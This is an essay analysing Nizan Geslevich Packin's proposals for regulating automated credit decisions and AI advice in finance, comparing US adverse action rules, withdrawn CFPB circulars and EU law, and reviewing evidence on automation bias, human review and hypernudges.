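# Nizan Geslevich Packin's proposals for regulating AI in financial services

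## Packin's work and the existing law on automated credit decisions

Nizan Geslevich Packin is a law professor who writes on financial regulation, consumer protection and technology policy. Baruch College, part of the City University of New York, lists her as a professor at its Zicklin School of Business, where she joined the law department in 2013. The University of Haifa also lists her on its law faculty. Before teaching, she practised for six years in the banking and corporate restructuring groups of the law firm Skadden, Arps in New York. She also clerked at Israel's Supreme Court and interned at the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and antitrust agency. She has advised Israeli and US regulators on open banking, the rules under which customers can pass their bank data to other firms, and she writes a column for Forbes.

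Much of this work concerns the automated decision: a decision about a person, such as a loan refusal, that software makes wholly or mainly. Packin has never gathered her proposals on the subject into one book. They sit in articles and chapters spread over a decade, several of them written with the legal scholar Yafit Lev-Aretz. Six matter most for finance:

- "On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked" (2016, with Lev-Aretz), in which the two propose a limited right against being judged for credit by one's social connections.
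- "RegTech, Compliance and Technology Judgment Rule" (2018, alone), on the software that firms use to comply with regulation.
- "Learning Algorithms & Discrimination" (2018, with Lev-Aretz), a chapter in a research handbook on law and AI.
- "Consumer Finance and AI: The Death of Second Opinions?" (2020, alone), which includes a survey experiment.
- "Decentralized Credit Scoring: Black Box 3.0" (2024, with Lev-Aretz), on credit scores in blockchain-based finance.
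- "Paywalling Humans" (2025), on firms that charge customers extra to deal with a person. Baruch lists it under Packin's name alone, though she had a co-author, O. Freiman, for a 2023 Forbes column on the same theme.

### From data to offer

To make an automated credit decision, a lender collects the application form, a file from a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment) and sometimes alternative data, which is information outside the traditional credit file, such as social media activity. A statistical model fitted to the records of past borrowers uses this data to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, and lenders usually express the estimate as a score. The lender then applies its own rules to the score, refusing applicants who fall below a cut-off and using the score to set the price of the loan for the rest.

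The link between score and price is mostly arithmetic. Take a loan that the borrower repays in one sum after a year. Let *c* be the lender's costs as a share of the loan, *p* the chance of default, and *L* the share of the sum due that the lender loses when a borrower defaults. The lender breaks even at the interest rate *r* for which

(1 + *r*)(1 − *pL*) = 1 + *c*.

If a lender's costs are 8% and it loses 60% of what a borrower owes in a default, a 6% chance of default leads to an interest rate of about 12%, and a 14% chance leads to about 18%. Data that raises the estimated chance of default from 6% to 14% therefore adds about six percentage points to the interest rate, whether or not the data is reliable.

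In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a lender for $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year. The lender's model uses data on the applicant's online contacts, and the lender offers 18% instead. With equal monthly payments and no fees, the monthly payment rises from about $332 to about $362, and the total interest rises by about $1,058, from about $1,957 to about $3,015. The lender has not refused the loan outright, which matters a good deal in both US and European law.

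### The US baseline

Two federal statutes do most of the work. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit bureaus and the lenders who use their reports. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. (Whether ECOA also reaches disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms one of these groups, is a separate dispute.)

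The two statutes require a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens its terms, and the notice must state the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, collected the rules on the notice's content in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Most of them come from Regulation B, the detailed rules under ECOA, and its official commentary. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must name the factors that its system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one, even if that factor would baffle the applicant. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

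FCRA also requires a lender to disclose when it relied on information from outside the application and its own files. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. Listing these factors does not satisfy ECOA's requirement to give specific reasons, so a lender may have to provide both.

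For the invented loan, if online contacts were a principal reason for the worse terms, an ECOA notice would have to name them but not explain why they predict default. The applicant might not get such a notice, however. Under Regulation B, a refusal to lend on substantially the requested terms is an adverse action unless the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it. An applicant who turns down the 18% loan must therefore receive reasons, but one who accepts it need not. FCRA partly fills this gap with a "risk-based pricing" notice, generally for borrowers who get materially worse terms than many of the lender's other customers because of a credit report. That notice covers the report and any credit score, but it does not have to give the lender's specific reasons. Rather perversely, an applicant who accepts the loan and pays the extra $1,058 can therefore learn less than one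 who declines it.

Complex models also make the scheme harder to apply, because a lender may not know why its own model marked someone down. In Circular 2022-03 the CFPB said that such a lender must still give specific reasons. It also read ECOA and Regulation B as barring lenders from using a complex algorithm if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Some lenders rely on "post-hoc" explanation tools, which approximate after the fact how a model reached its decision. The CFPB did not rule these out, but said lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

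The second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first issued in September 2023, addresses how lenders use the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. A lender with an unusual model could tick the closest reason on the list, even if it was not the real one. The CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons do not specifically and accurately give the principal ones. They also generally may not use reasons so broad or vague that they obscure the real ones. For example, a lender that marked the applicant down for online contacts could not tick a box about income.

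Neither circular is in force today. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for both. The text of the 2022 circular is still on the agency's website, so it is easy to mistake for current guidance. The agency withdrew the two circulars in a batch of 67 documents and gave its reasons in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and lowers compliance costs, it is cutting back its enforcement anyway, and it does not think that anyone's reliance on the old guidance justifies keeping it. The notice contains no specific criticism of either circular. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it will not rely on the documents or prioritize enforcing them during its review.

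The withdrawal changed lenders' legal duty little, because guidance of this kind never bound them by itself and ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary were left unchanged. Regulation B already contained the core of the second circular. An appendix warns lenders that checking the closest listed factor is not enough if it is not the factor they actually used. The bar on unexplainable models is in a weaker position because the regulation does not state it. The CFPB inferred it from the duty to give accurate reasons. The inference looks sound, since a lender that cannot find the reasons cannot state them, but the agency no longer endorses it.

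The larger loss is in enforcement. The CFPB pointed to other enforcers with overlapping powers, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the states. Private lawsuits also remain possible. The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that publishes manuals for consumer lawyers, has explained how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, and says many of the 67 have "significant utility" there (NCLC 2025).

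### The EU baseline

If the same lender made the same offer in the European Union, one relevant rule would be Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital in the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to credit bureaus in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score in deciding whether to contract with the person.

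But the exceptions are wide. A firm may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The rule also may not cover the invented loan, since the recital refers to refusal and this applicant got an offer. It is arguable whether six extra percentage points affect someone "similarly significantly". An applicant who wins that argument will often get a right to have a person look at the case, which is useful but much weaker than a ban.

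The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the system more than the individual decision. Its main duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 5(b) covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score. Banks have watched this point closely because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, they already face strict rules on many of the same models.

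The duties fall on two kinds of firm. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users for short. A lender that buys a scoring model from a vendor is a deployer, and one that builds and runs its own is both.

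The category's boundaries are less certain. The fullest reading so far is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), presented on 19 May 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the guidelines will not be binding even once final, and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission defines evaluating creditworthiness as assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay. It gives income, payment history, age, education and place of residence as examples of the data used, but the list is open, so a model that uses online contacts is still covered. A credit agency's system falls in the category even if another firm makes the loan decision. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft, adding a human reviewer cannot by itself take a system out of the category,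 because the Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems.

Under the Commission's draft, a system that only sets prices falls outside point 5(b), even if it uses the output of a credit assessment, but a system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one integrated process is covered. The lender's model in the invented loan is therefore high-risk if it does both jobs. If the lender splits it into two systems, the scoring system stays high-risk and the one that sets the 18% rate does not. The scoring system still carries the duties, which limits what the lender gains by splitting the model, but those duties would not cover a flaw found only in the pricing step.

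The draft also limits the category to essential private services, which include ordinary loans, mortgages and bank accounts. It excludes premium credit cards and special loans, such as those for leisure or travel. To use this exclusion, a provider must show that its system is meant solely for non-essential services.

The Act makes one express exception, for systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission's standard example is a tool that spots forged identity cards or altered bank statements. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, but a system that meets this test stays outside the category even if its output is later used in a credit assessment. Anti-money-laundering checks do not count as fraud detection. They fall outside point 5(b) because they do not assess creditworthiness, but they are covered if the lender links them to a system that does.

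Packin has written repeatedly about robo-advice, meaning software that recommends or manages investments, and it too appears to fall outside. The draft's treatment of credit does not address robo-advisers by name, but it classes the purchase of stocks and securities as a non-essential service. It also excludes tools that assess whether a product suits a customer, provided they play no part in judging creditworthiness. The neighbouring category for life and health insurance does not cover insurance-based investment products either. A robo-adviser that also scored its customers for ordinary loans would be treated differently.

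None of the high-risk duties yet applies to credit scoring. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were running late. The European Union also kept an exemption for high-risk systems already in use by that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities. A private lender that starts using its contact-scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could therefore keep using it without ever meeting the duties.

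## Limits on data and duties to explain

*On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* (2016), by Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz, describes lenders that were already judging people by their online contacts. Lenddo, a start-up based in Hong Kong, asked applicants for access to their social media profiles and used what it found to calculate a score, which it then used to decide whether to lend and on what terms. If a borrower defaulted, Lenddo could alert the borrower's friends and lower their scores as well. At one point it checked messages for shared slang as a sign that two people were close. Facebook patented a cruder method, in which the lender averages the credit ratings of the applicant's connections and rejects the application if the average is too low.

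The case for such lending is that ordinary credit files leave many people out. In 2015 the CFPB counted about 26 million Americans with no credit record and another 19 million whose records were too thin or too old to score. A lender that can learn about these people from another source may be able to lend to them.

The article cites a 2015 study by Yanhao Wei and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who found that data about borrowers' social networks had an ambiguous effect on the accuracy of credit scores. LendUp, a US lender, said in 2016 that it had experimented successfully with social data but did not use it in lending decisions, partly because the law was uncertain. By then Lenddo had stopped lending and was selling its scoring software. The article is therefore mostly a warning about a practice its authors expected to spread, and it contains little evidence of harm to actual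 borrowers.

### The harms

The first alleged harm is pressure to choose friends strategically. If contacts affect the price of a loan, a calculating borrower will drop friends who went bankrupt, lost their jobs or live in a poor neighborhood. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz expect some borrowers to keep their friends and pay more, because they can afford to or never think about it. They expect others to leave social networks to hide a weak record, which is likely to backfire. Since people with good records have every reason to show them, lenders will treat silence as a bad sign.

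If enough people prune their contacts, social networks will become more segregated by wealth. The two authors think this would spread offline, because people use online networks to keep up friendships they made in person. Poorer people would then lose the weak ties to former classmates and colleagues that help people move up. Research supports several steps in this argument, but nobody had measured the whole process. The first step, that people would drop friends for a cheaper loan, rests largely on analogies, such as students who clean up their profiles before applying to college. Wei and colleagues thought it unclear how large the extra segregation would be.

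The authors accept that an applicant may trade personal details for a lower rate, but they object on privacy grounds to lenders using information shared by the applicant's friends, who have not agreed to this. They rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which moving information from the setting where someone shared it to one with different norms violates privacy. Someone who posts a photo for friends does not expect a lender to use it to assess one of them. The authors admit that this argument gets weaker as the practice becomes familiar, since people would come to expect it.

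The last harm is opacity. Applicants cannot see which data counted, so they cannot correct mistakes, and combining several datasets multiplies the mistakes. A model may also infer things nobody disclosed. In one study the article cites, researchers used Facebook likes alone to predict traits such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with 80 to 90% accuracy.

### Why not disclosure or discrimination law?

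The authors consider requiring lenders to name the online sources they search and tell applicants which information led to a decision, but they think this would not achieve enough. Modern financial products are often too complex to describe usefully, and a firm may not understand its own system well enough to explain it. Consumers have limited time and attention. A 2015 review by the research organization RAND found that long disclosure documents had not helped people choose well among mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and mutual funds. Disclosure also does not change lenders' incentives.

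The evidence from long documents applies less well to adverse action notices, which are short, concern one person and arrive after a decision that the person cares about. The authors do not discuss this difference. Their point about incentives is much stronger, and they could have taken it further. A notice telling applicants that they lost six percentage points because of their contacts gives them a reason to find better ones, so accurate disclosure could speed up the pruning of contacts that the article warns about. The authors call disclosure a key part of financial regulation, but object to relying on it alone.

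They give three reasons to doubt that the theory of disparate impact would work. First, traditional credit scores already produce worse results for some minorities, and litigation has not reformed the system. Second, it was unclear whether the theory applied to algorithmic decisions. Third, a plaintiff would need source code, logs and programmers' notes, which firms protect as trade secrets. Even a successful lawsuit would miss much of the problem, because the friends whose posts a lender reads may not belong to any protected group.

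### The right to be unnetworked

The authors propose a general ban, with exceptions, on creditors obtaining or using "social information" to assess creditworthiness. They define this term broadly as information from a social network or the consumer about the consumer's past, present or future social ties, online or in person. The definition also covers the social activities that a platform provides to the consumer and payments for its premium services. It excludes sales and financial transactions that a social network merely handles.

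A creditor that receives social information without asking for it has not broken the rule, but may use it only under one of five exceptions:

- **Guarantees.** The creditor may consider that someone with a personal tie to the applicant has agreed to guarantee the loan.
- **Legal duties.** It may use social information where federal, state or local law requires this.
- **Special programs.** It may use it in a program for people with thin or no credit files, such as students and immigrants, if a written plan sets out whom the program serves and how.
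- **Fraud.** It may use as much as it needs to prevent or detect fraud, and may have to show that it needed the information and actually used it for this.
- **The consumer's request.** It may use it if the consumer makes a formal, detailed request and the creditor documents it. The request may not leave the consumer worse off than under the creditor's existing criteria.

A separate rule covers "derivative" social information, meaning information about the social ties of the applicant's contacts. A creditor may never analyze, use or store this information independently of the applicant's own social information. This would stop a creditor from building files on an applicant's friends in case those friends later apply for a loan.

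The model for these proposals is a 2003 amendment to the FCRA, a US statute, that limits creditors' ability to obtain or use medical information. Regulators then wrote narrow exceptions. Knowing that a borrower is terminally ill would help a lender predict repayment, but Congress decided that other values mattered more. The authors also cite the federal ban on genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment, and public resistance to charging airline passengers by weight. The medical rule is the best precedent because it is in the same statute and restricts the same kind of decision.

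The right covers less than the problem the article describes. It would not stop a lender from marking down applicants who type only in capital letters, because typing style is not information about social ties. It also protects friends imperfectly. The article's main privacy complaint is that friends never consented, yet the fifth exception requires only the applicant's consent. Once the applicant makes the request, the lender may look at the ties and, it seems, at the friends' own connections too.

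The bigger difficulty with the fifth exception is economic. Suppose a lender has two equally sized groups of applicants, one with a 6% chance of default and the other with 14%. With the costs and losses assumed earlier (8% and 60%), a lender that cannot tell the groups apart breaks even by charging everyone about 14.9%. If the safer applicants all ask the lender to look at their contacts, and get a rate of 12.0%, only the riskier group is left at the standard rate. The lender must then charge that group 17.9% to break even.

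The rule compares each consumer's treatment with the lender's existing criteria, but nothing in the proposal stops a lender from raising its standard rate as losses come in. The authors thought they had prevented this, because they say in a footnote that the exception creates no new baseline and that lenders would draw no negative inferences about people who do not opt in. Yet they themselves describe the same process, in which staying silent comes to count against people. The exception is safer for people whom the lender would otherwise have refused, because they have no standard rate to lose. The authors present the whole right as a first attempt and invite others to refine the exceptions, and this exception needs refining.

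### Access to bank data

People with thin credit files need another way to show they can repay, and bank records are more direct evidence than information about their friends. Geslevich Packin (2020), in *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!*, examined the dispute over access to these records. US banks had threatened to block data aggregators, the middlemen that pass customers' account data to financial apps, even when customers had agreed to share it. The banks cited privacy and security, but they also stood to lose customers.

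*Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* mainly proposes a single consumer data right that would let all institutions connect to one another's data systems. The proposal draws on Australia's Consumer Data Right, introduced in 2019, which lets consumers decide whether a business must release the data it holds about them to another provider of their choice (Jevglevskaja and Buckley, 2022). The paper also suggests regulating aggregators as gatekeepers, in ways similar to the regulation of credit rating agencies. In 2020, US consumers had a legal right to their own financial data, but it was unclear whether this right extended to firms acting with their permission.

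However, a right to move data does not limit what the recipient may do with it. The 2016 article mentions that some card companies treated payments for marriage counseling as a sign of risk and cut customers' credit lines. A bank statement shows such payments, and the right to be unnetworked would not cover them.

### Data, assumptions and models that nobody can trace

Geslevich Packin (2020) returned to explanation in *Consumer Finance and AI*, an article on people who follow software without checking it. It opens with a traveler who distrusts the travel time on the navigation app Waze and checks Google Maps, which gives the same answer. The traveler does not realize that Google owns Waze and has integrated the two. Packin wants people to get second opinions, and thinks a different algorithm can provide one if it uses different data and assumptions.

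This implies a duty to explain what data and assumptions each tool uses, because users cannot otherwise tell whether a second tool is independent of the first. For a credit score, that might mean telling an applicant that the model uses online contacts, that its makers fitted it to borrowers from certain years, and that it assumes people repay about as reliably as their friends do.

Such a duty would require less than a full account of how the model reached its result, which Geslevich Packin concedes may be impossible to give. With some machine-learning systems, analysts can see the inputs and outputs but cannot tell which relationships between variables produced the result, or at what stage. The article gives the example of software that reads handwritten digits, because it is hard to know which features of a shape the software relies on.

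This concession is too pessimistic as a general rule for credit. Many credit models are simple scorecards that add up points for each factor, and anyone who has the scorecard can trace the result. Packin also describes the digit reader as "unsupervised", although engineers normally train such systems, like credit models, on examples with known answers. The concession does hold for some complex models, where a lender could still disclose its data and assumptions even if it could not honestly give specific reasons.

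A duty like this is compatible with the 2016 article, which objected only to relying on disclosure alone. The 2020 article calls for outside audits of algorithms as well as second opinions. The earlier doubt about whether people pay attention to disclosures still applies, because someone who accepts a computer's recommendation without looking further is unlikely to read a page about its training data. The information would probably be more useful to a lawyer, a journalist or a rival firm that could act on it.

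### What US and EU law require

US law does little to limit the data lenders can use. Federal credit statutes restrict the use of medical information and ban discrimination, but they don't otherwise stop a lender from using an applicant's online contacts. US law relies mostly on adverse action notices, which must give specific reasons for decisions such as denying credit. Before the CFPB withdrew its circulars, it said lenders had to give these reasons however complex their models were.

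European law now goes further than Packin and Lev-Aretz did. The EU's new consumer credit law, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Under Article 18, social networks do not count as an external source for this purpose, even if an applicant has a thin credit file or wants the lender to look at them. This closes the loophole in the fifth exception, but it also shuts out anyone whom social data would have helped. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly national authorities will read them. For example, a phone's address book is not obviously a social network, although a lender would struggle to describe it as information about someone's finances.

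Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for bias and state their assumptions about what it measures. Packin's second opinions would need similar information, but Article 10 does not require anyone to show it to the applicant.

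Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some social scoring outright. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The first condition resembles Nissenbaum's theory, and giving someone a worse loan because of their friends seems to meet it. However, the Act's preamble protects lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and the Act clearly allows credit scoring to continue. A lender that took its data from a social network in breach of the credit directive would find it hard to claim this protection.

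In 2020, Packin reported that scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of such decisions, but its clearest mention of a right to an explanation is in a non-binding recital. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a firm might show how much different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court,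 which then weighs the two sides' interests.

That is considerably more than US law requires, because it covers how a factor affected the decision as well as which factor it was. But it applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, a threshold the credit directive doesn't have. Under the directive, whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision.

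Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it may matter little for consumer loans. It also depends on the high-risk category, so it does not yet cover credit scoring.

### The declined 18% offer

Suppose the applicant in the loan example turns down the 18% offer, and online contacts were the main reason for it.

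| Rules | Could the lender use the contacts? | What the applicant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| US law | Yes, within discrimination law | That online contacts were a principal reason |
| Right to be unnetworked | Only under one of the five exceptions | Nothing extra, as the right includes no notice of its own |
| EU credit directive and GDPR | No, if they came from a social network | On request, how the lender assessed the application and how the contacts affected the result |
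| AI Act | Doubtful, because of Article 5 | From December 2027, the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if other EU law does not already give this |

The lender would give the most useful answer by following the Court of Justice's suggestion and telling the applicant that the offer would have been 12% without the contact data. An applicant in the EU, unlike one in the United States, would have a right to the lender's specific reasons even after accepting the loan.

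An applicant cannot tell from an 18% offer whether the lender looked at data about their friends, so the right in the EU column to hear about the data used can help even when the lender should not have used it. Packin and Lev-Aretz treated disclosure as a weak alternative to banning the data, and did not say how anyone would detect a breach of the ban. A US version of their right would depend heavily on the adverse action notice, and on lenders filling it in honestly.

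## Human review and second opinions

An applicant who learns that their online contacts raised their interest rate to 18% can ask the lender to review the decision or ask someone else for a second opinion. In *Consumer Finance and AI*, Geslevich Packin argues that people are losing the habit of doing either because they trust computers too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation instead of looking for more information. She calls the result "the death of the second opinion" and supports this idea with a survey experiment.

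### The 2020 experiment

Geslevich Packin recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. She asked them to imagine investing part of their savings in the stock market on the advice of either a reputable stockbroker or a "reputable online automated investment advisor". She also varied the share of savings invested (15% or 60%), and each person saw only one of the four versions. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that they had got the best possible recommendation. She then told them that the investment had fallen 30% and asked how likely they were to use the same service again.

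People with the automated adviser were more confident. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gave a p-value of 0.00. Regressions on the 404 respondents who answered about 15% of their savings and the 373 who answered about 60% showed a difference in the same direction, after controlling for age, gender, class, education, race and politics. After the loss, people were still more willing to go back to the automated adviser than to the stockbroker. A footnote misprints the p-value for this second result as 0.14, which would not be significant. The same footnote later gives the probability as 0.14%, and the appendix gives 0.0014.

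The difference is probably real for these respondents, who had no money at stake, but its meaning is less clear. Geslevich Packin concedes that people who earn money through online surveys may trust algorithms more than the public does. She also notes that Americans trust bankers and business executives much less than nurses or doctors, and that the effect might be weaker for the trusted professions. The experiment may therefore have measured distrust of stockbrokers as much as trust in software.

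The question about the loss is weaker evidence than it looks. The automated adviser started ahead, and nobody rated their willingness to use either service before the loss, so the answers cannot show which adviser lost more trust. A 30% fall also does not clearly mean the advice was bad, since good advice can lose money in a bad market.

The biggest gap is that the survey never asked about second opinions. Someone can feel confident in an automated adviser and still check another website. As evidence that people fail to check, the article cites CFPB research finding that not comparing mortgages costs the average homebuyer about $300 a year. But people also fail to shop around when a human broker arranges the mortgage, so this is weak evidence about algorithms.

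### Do people follow financial advice from AI?

The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had found something close to the opposite, which they called algorithm aversion. They paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgment and an algorithm's. Most people who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it, but those who had seen its results were much less likely to, even when it had outperformed them. People were more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Geslevich Packin discusses this work in a long footnote but does not really reconcile it with her own. The results may differ because Dietvorst's participants watched the algorithm make errors and could fall back on their own judgment, while hers read about a single loss.

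Newer studies of financial advice also fit her result poorly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean pension savers to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus for good performance. The savers then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their choice. About 81% did, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, but on average they moved only about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios showed up in the final choices. The study had no human adviser for comparison, but the savers clearly did not follow the AI blindly.

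*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 field experiment in which 130 customers of a large German savings bank decided whether to invest in a series of personal loans. When the advice was identical, 79% of final decisions followed it if the researchers said a banker had produced it with an AI, compared with 68% if they said it came from the AI alone. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), a survey experiment with 285 US participants, people rated expert advice above AI advice on 8 of 10 measures, even when neither was labelled. But in a 2025 study by Merkle, cited in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a professional's. People's preferences seem to depend heavily on who the human is and what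 the task is.

People still seem to seek second opinions. In a Gallup survey reported in Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, 73% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had done their own research online, 35% had asked family, 32% had gone to a professional adviser and 18% had used AI tools. With news, social media and friends included, the shares total 207%, so people consulted at least two kinds of source on average. AI use may be higher than the survey suggests, since about half of the respondents in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reported using language models for personal financial advice.

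All of this concerns advice that people are free to ignore. A loan refusal is different, because the applicant has an obvious reason to dislike it. Trust is also lower in finance. Consumer Reports (2026) found that fewer than one in ten Americans completely trust financial companies to use AI responsibly. In automated credit decisions, automation bias is more worrying in the employee who reviews the result than in the applicant.

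### Why a human reviewer may not help

The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention in many fully automated decisions. Geslevich Packin gives two reasons why this may not produce a real second opinion. The reviewer may believe that the algorithm is more accurate than any human, and so defer to it even when the evidence contradicts its result. The reviewer also cannot forget a result they have already seen. She compares reviewers to jurors whom a judge has told to ignore inadmissible evidence. Research suggests that both jurors and judges find this very hard.

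Packin's main example of deference is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In her account, the crew trusted a computer that had recorded the plane as a fighter. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, and that crew members had reported it as descending. The incident is therefore better evidence that people misread computers under stress than that they defer to them.

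The jury comparison is more useful but not exact, because a juror must disregard the evidence altogether, while a reviewer may treat a credit score as one fact among several. Having the reviewer judge the application before seeing the computer's answer is also a partial fix. Yang and colleagues tried this with 27 experienced bankers, who assessed each loan before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. The bankers moved towards the AI, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their advice was about as accurate as the AI's. These bankers earned a bonus for being right and had only ten loans each to consider, so someone working through a queue of complaints may take less care.

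*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) offers better evidence on lending, using data from 2007 to 2020 from LendingClub, a large US lending platform. LendingClub's algorithm set an interest rate for each borrower, and the company also picked some borrowers at random for human verification. The researchers could therefore compare borrowers who had identical observable credit profiles but differed in whether a human had checked them. The borrowers who were checked paid significantly higher rates, and the increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. Since a higher rate can itself cause defaults, the researchers used a 2016 funding shock at LendingClub to separate the two explanations, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted real risk.

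Woo and colleagues think the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. Some reviewers may also have learned new information, since verification often involves checking documents. Either way, they did not simply copy the algorithm's answer, which is evidence against the claim that reviewers always defer.

It is not good news for applicants, though. In the researchers' model, reviewers raise rates partly because they have spotted a risk and partly out of caution, because some mistakes cost them more than others. An applicant wants a review to catch a rate that is too high, but a reviewer who works for the lender has more reason to look for one that is too low. Geslevich Packin concentrates on what reviewers believe, but their incentives may matter more.

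Human reviewers' authority to override the software also matters. In a footnote, Packin describes Serge Egelman, a computer security researcher whose bank's fraud software kept locking his account. The bank's staff said they could do nothing, and Amazon's staff later told him much the same about their own system. An unbiased reviewer without that authority would not have helped in either case.

### Warnings, hypernudges and rival algorithms

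Geslevich Packin proposes that automated tools offer alternative opinions alongside their results, and show users the data and assumptions behind them. She would add a "second opinion warning" explaining that different algorithms use different data, or treat the same data differently. She also wants software that searches for alternatives, compares them and negotiates on the user's behalf.

A warning alone would probably do little. Choi and colleagues added a short explanation to half of their AI recommendations and found no detectable change in how closely people followed them. This suggests that people pay little attention to a paragraph beside a recommendation, although an explanation is not the same as a warning.

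Her stronger remedy is the hypernudge, Karen Yeung's term for a prompt that data analysis continually adapts to the individual user. Some people already doubt what a computer recommends and need no reminder, while others accept whatever it recommends. If a customer accepts every loan offer within seconds, a bank's app might show that customer a prompt to compare lenders.

But this is also a way of steering people. Yeung wrote about hypernudges largely out of concern, and Geslevich Packin quotes a description of them as working "continuously and invisibly". Elsewhere in the same article, she defends people's sense of free choice. Hypernudges also require knowledge about the people they steer, and she quotes the privacy scholar Paul Schwartz's warning that the more others know about a person, the easier it is to force that person's obedience.

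An experiment by Greubel and colleagues shows that whoever controls a chatbot can use it to improve or worsen people's investment choices. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better whatever the market did, although this was hard to see. A chatbot instructed to promote the better fund raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, while one instructed to promote the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. Human advisers with a commission had smaller effects in both directions.

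A well-designed hypernudge could therefore help a lot, but a lender that ran one would have a strong incentive not to send customers to its rivals. The 2020 article does not say who should run it. A visible prompt that gave every customer the same list of competitors would avoid most of the danger, but it would no longer be a hypernudge.

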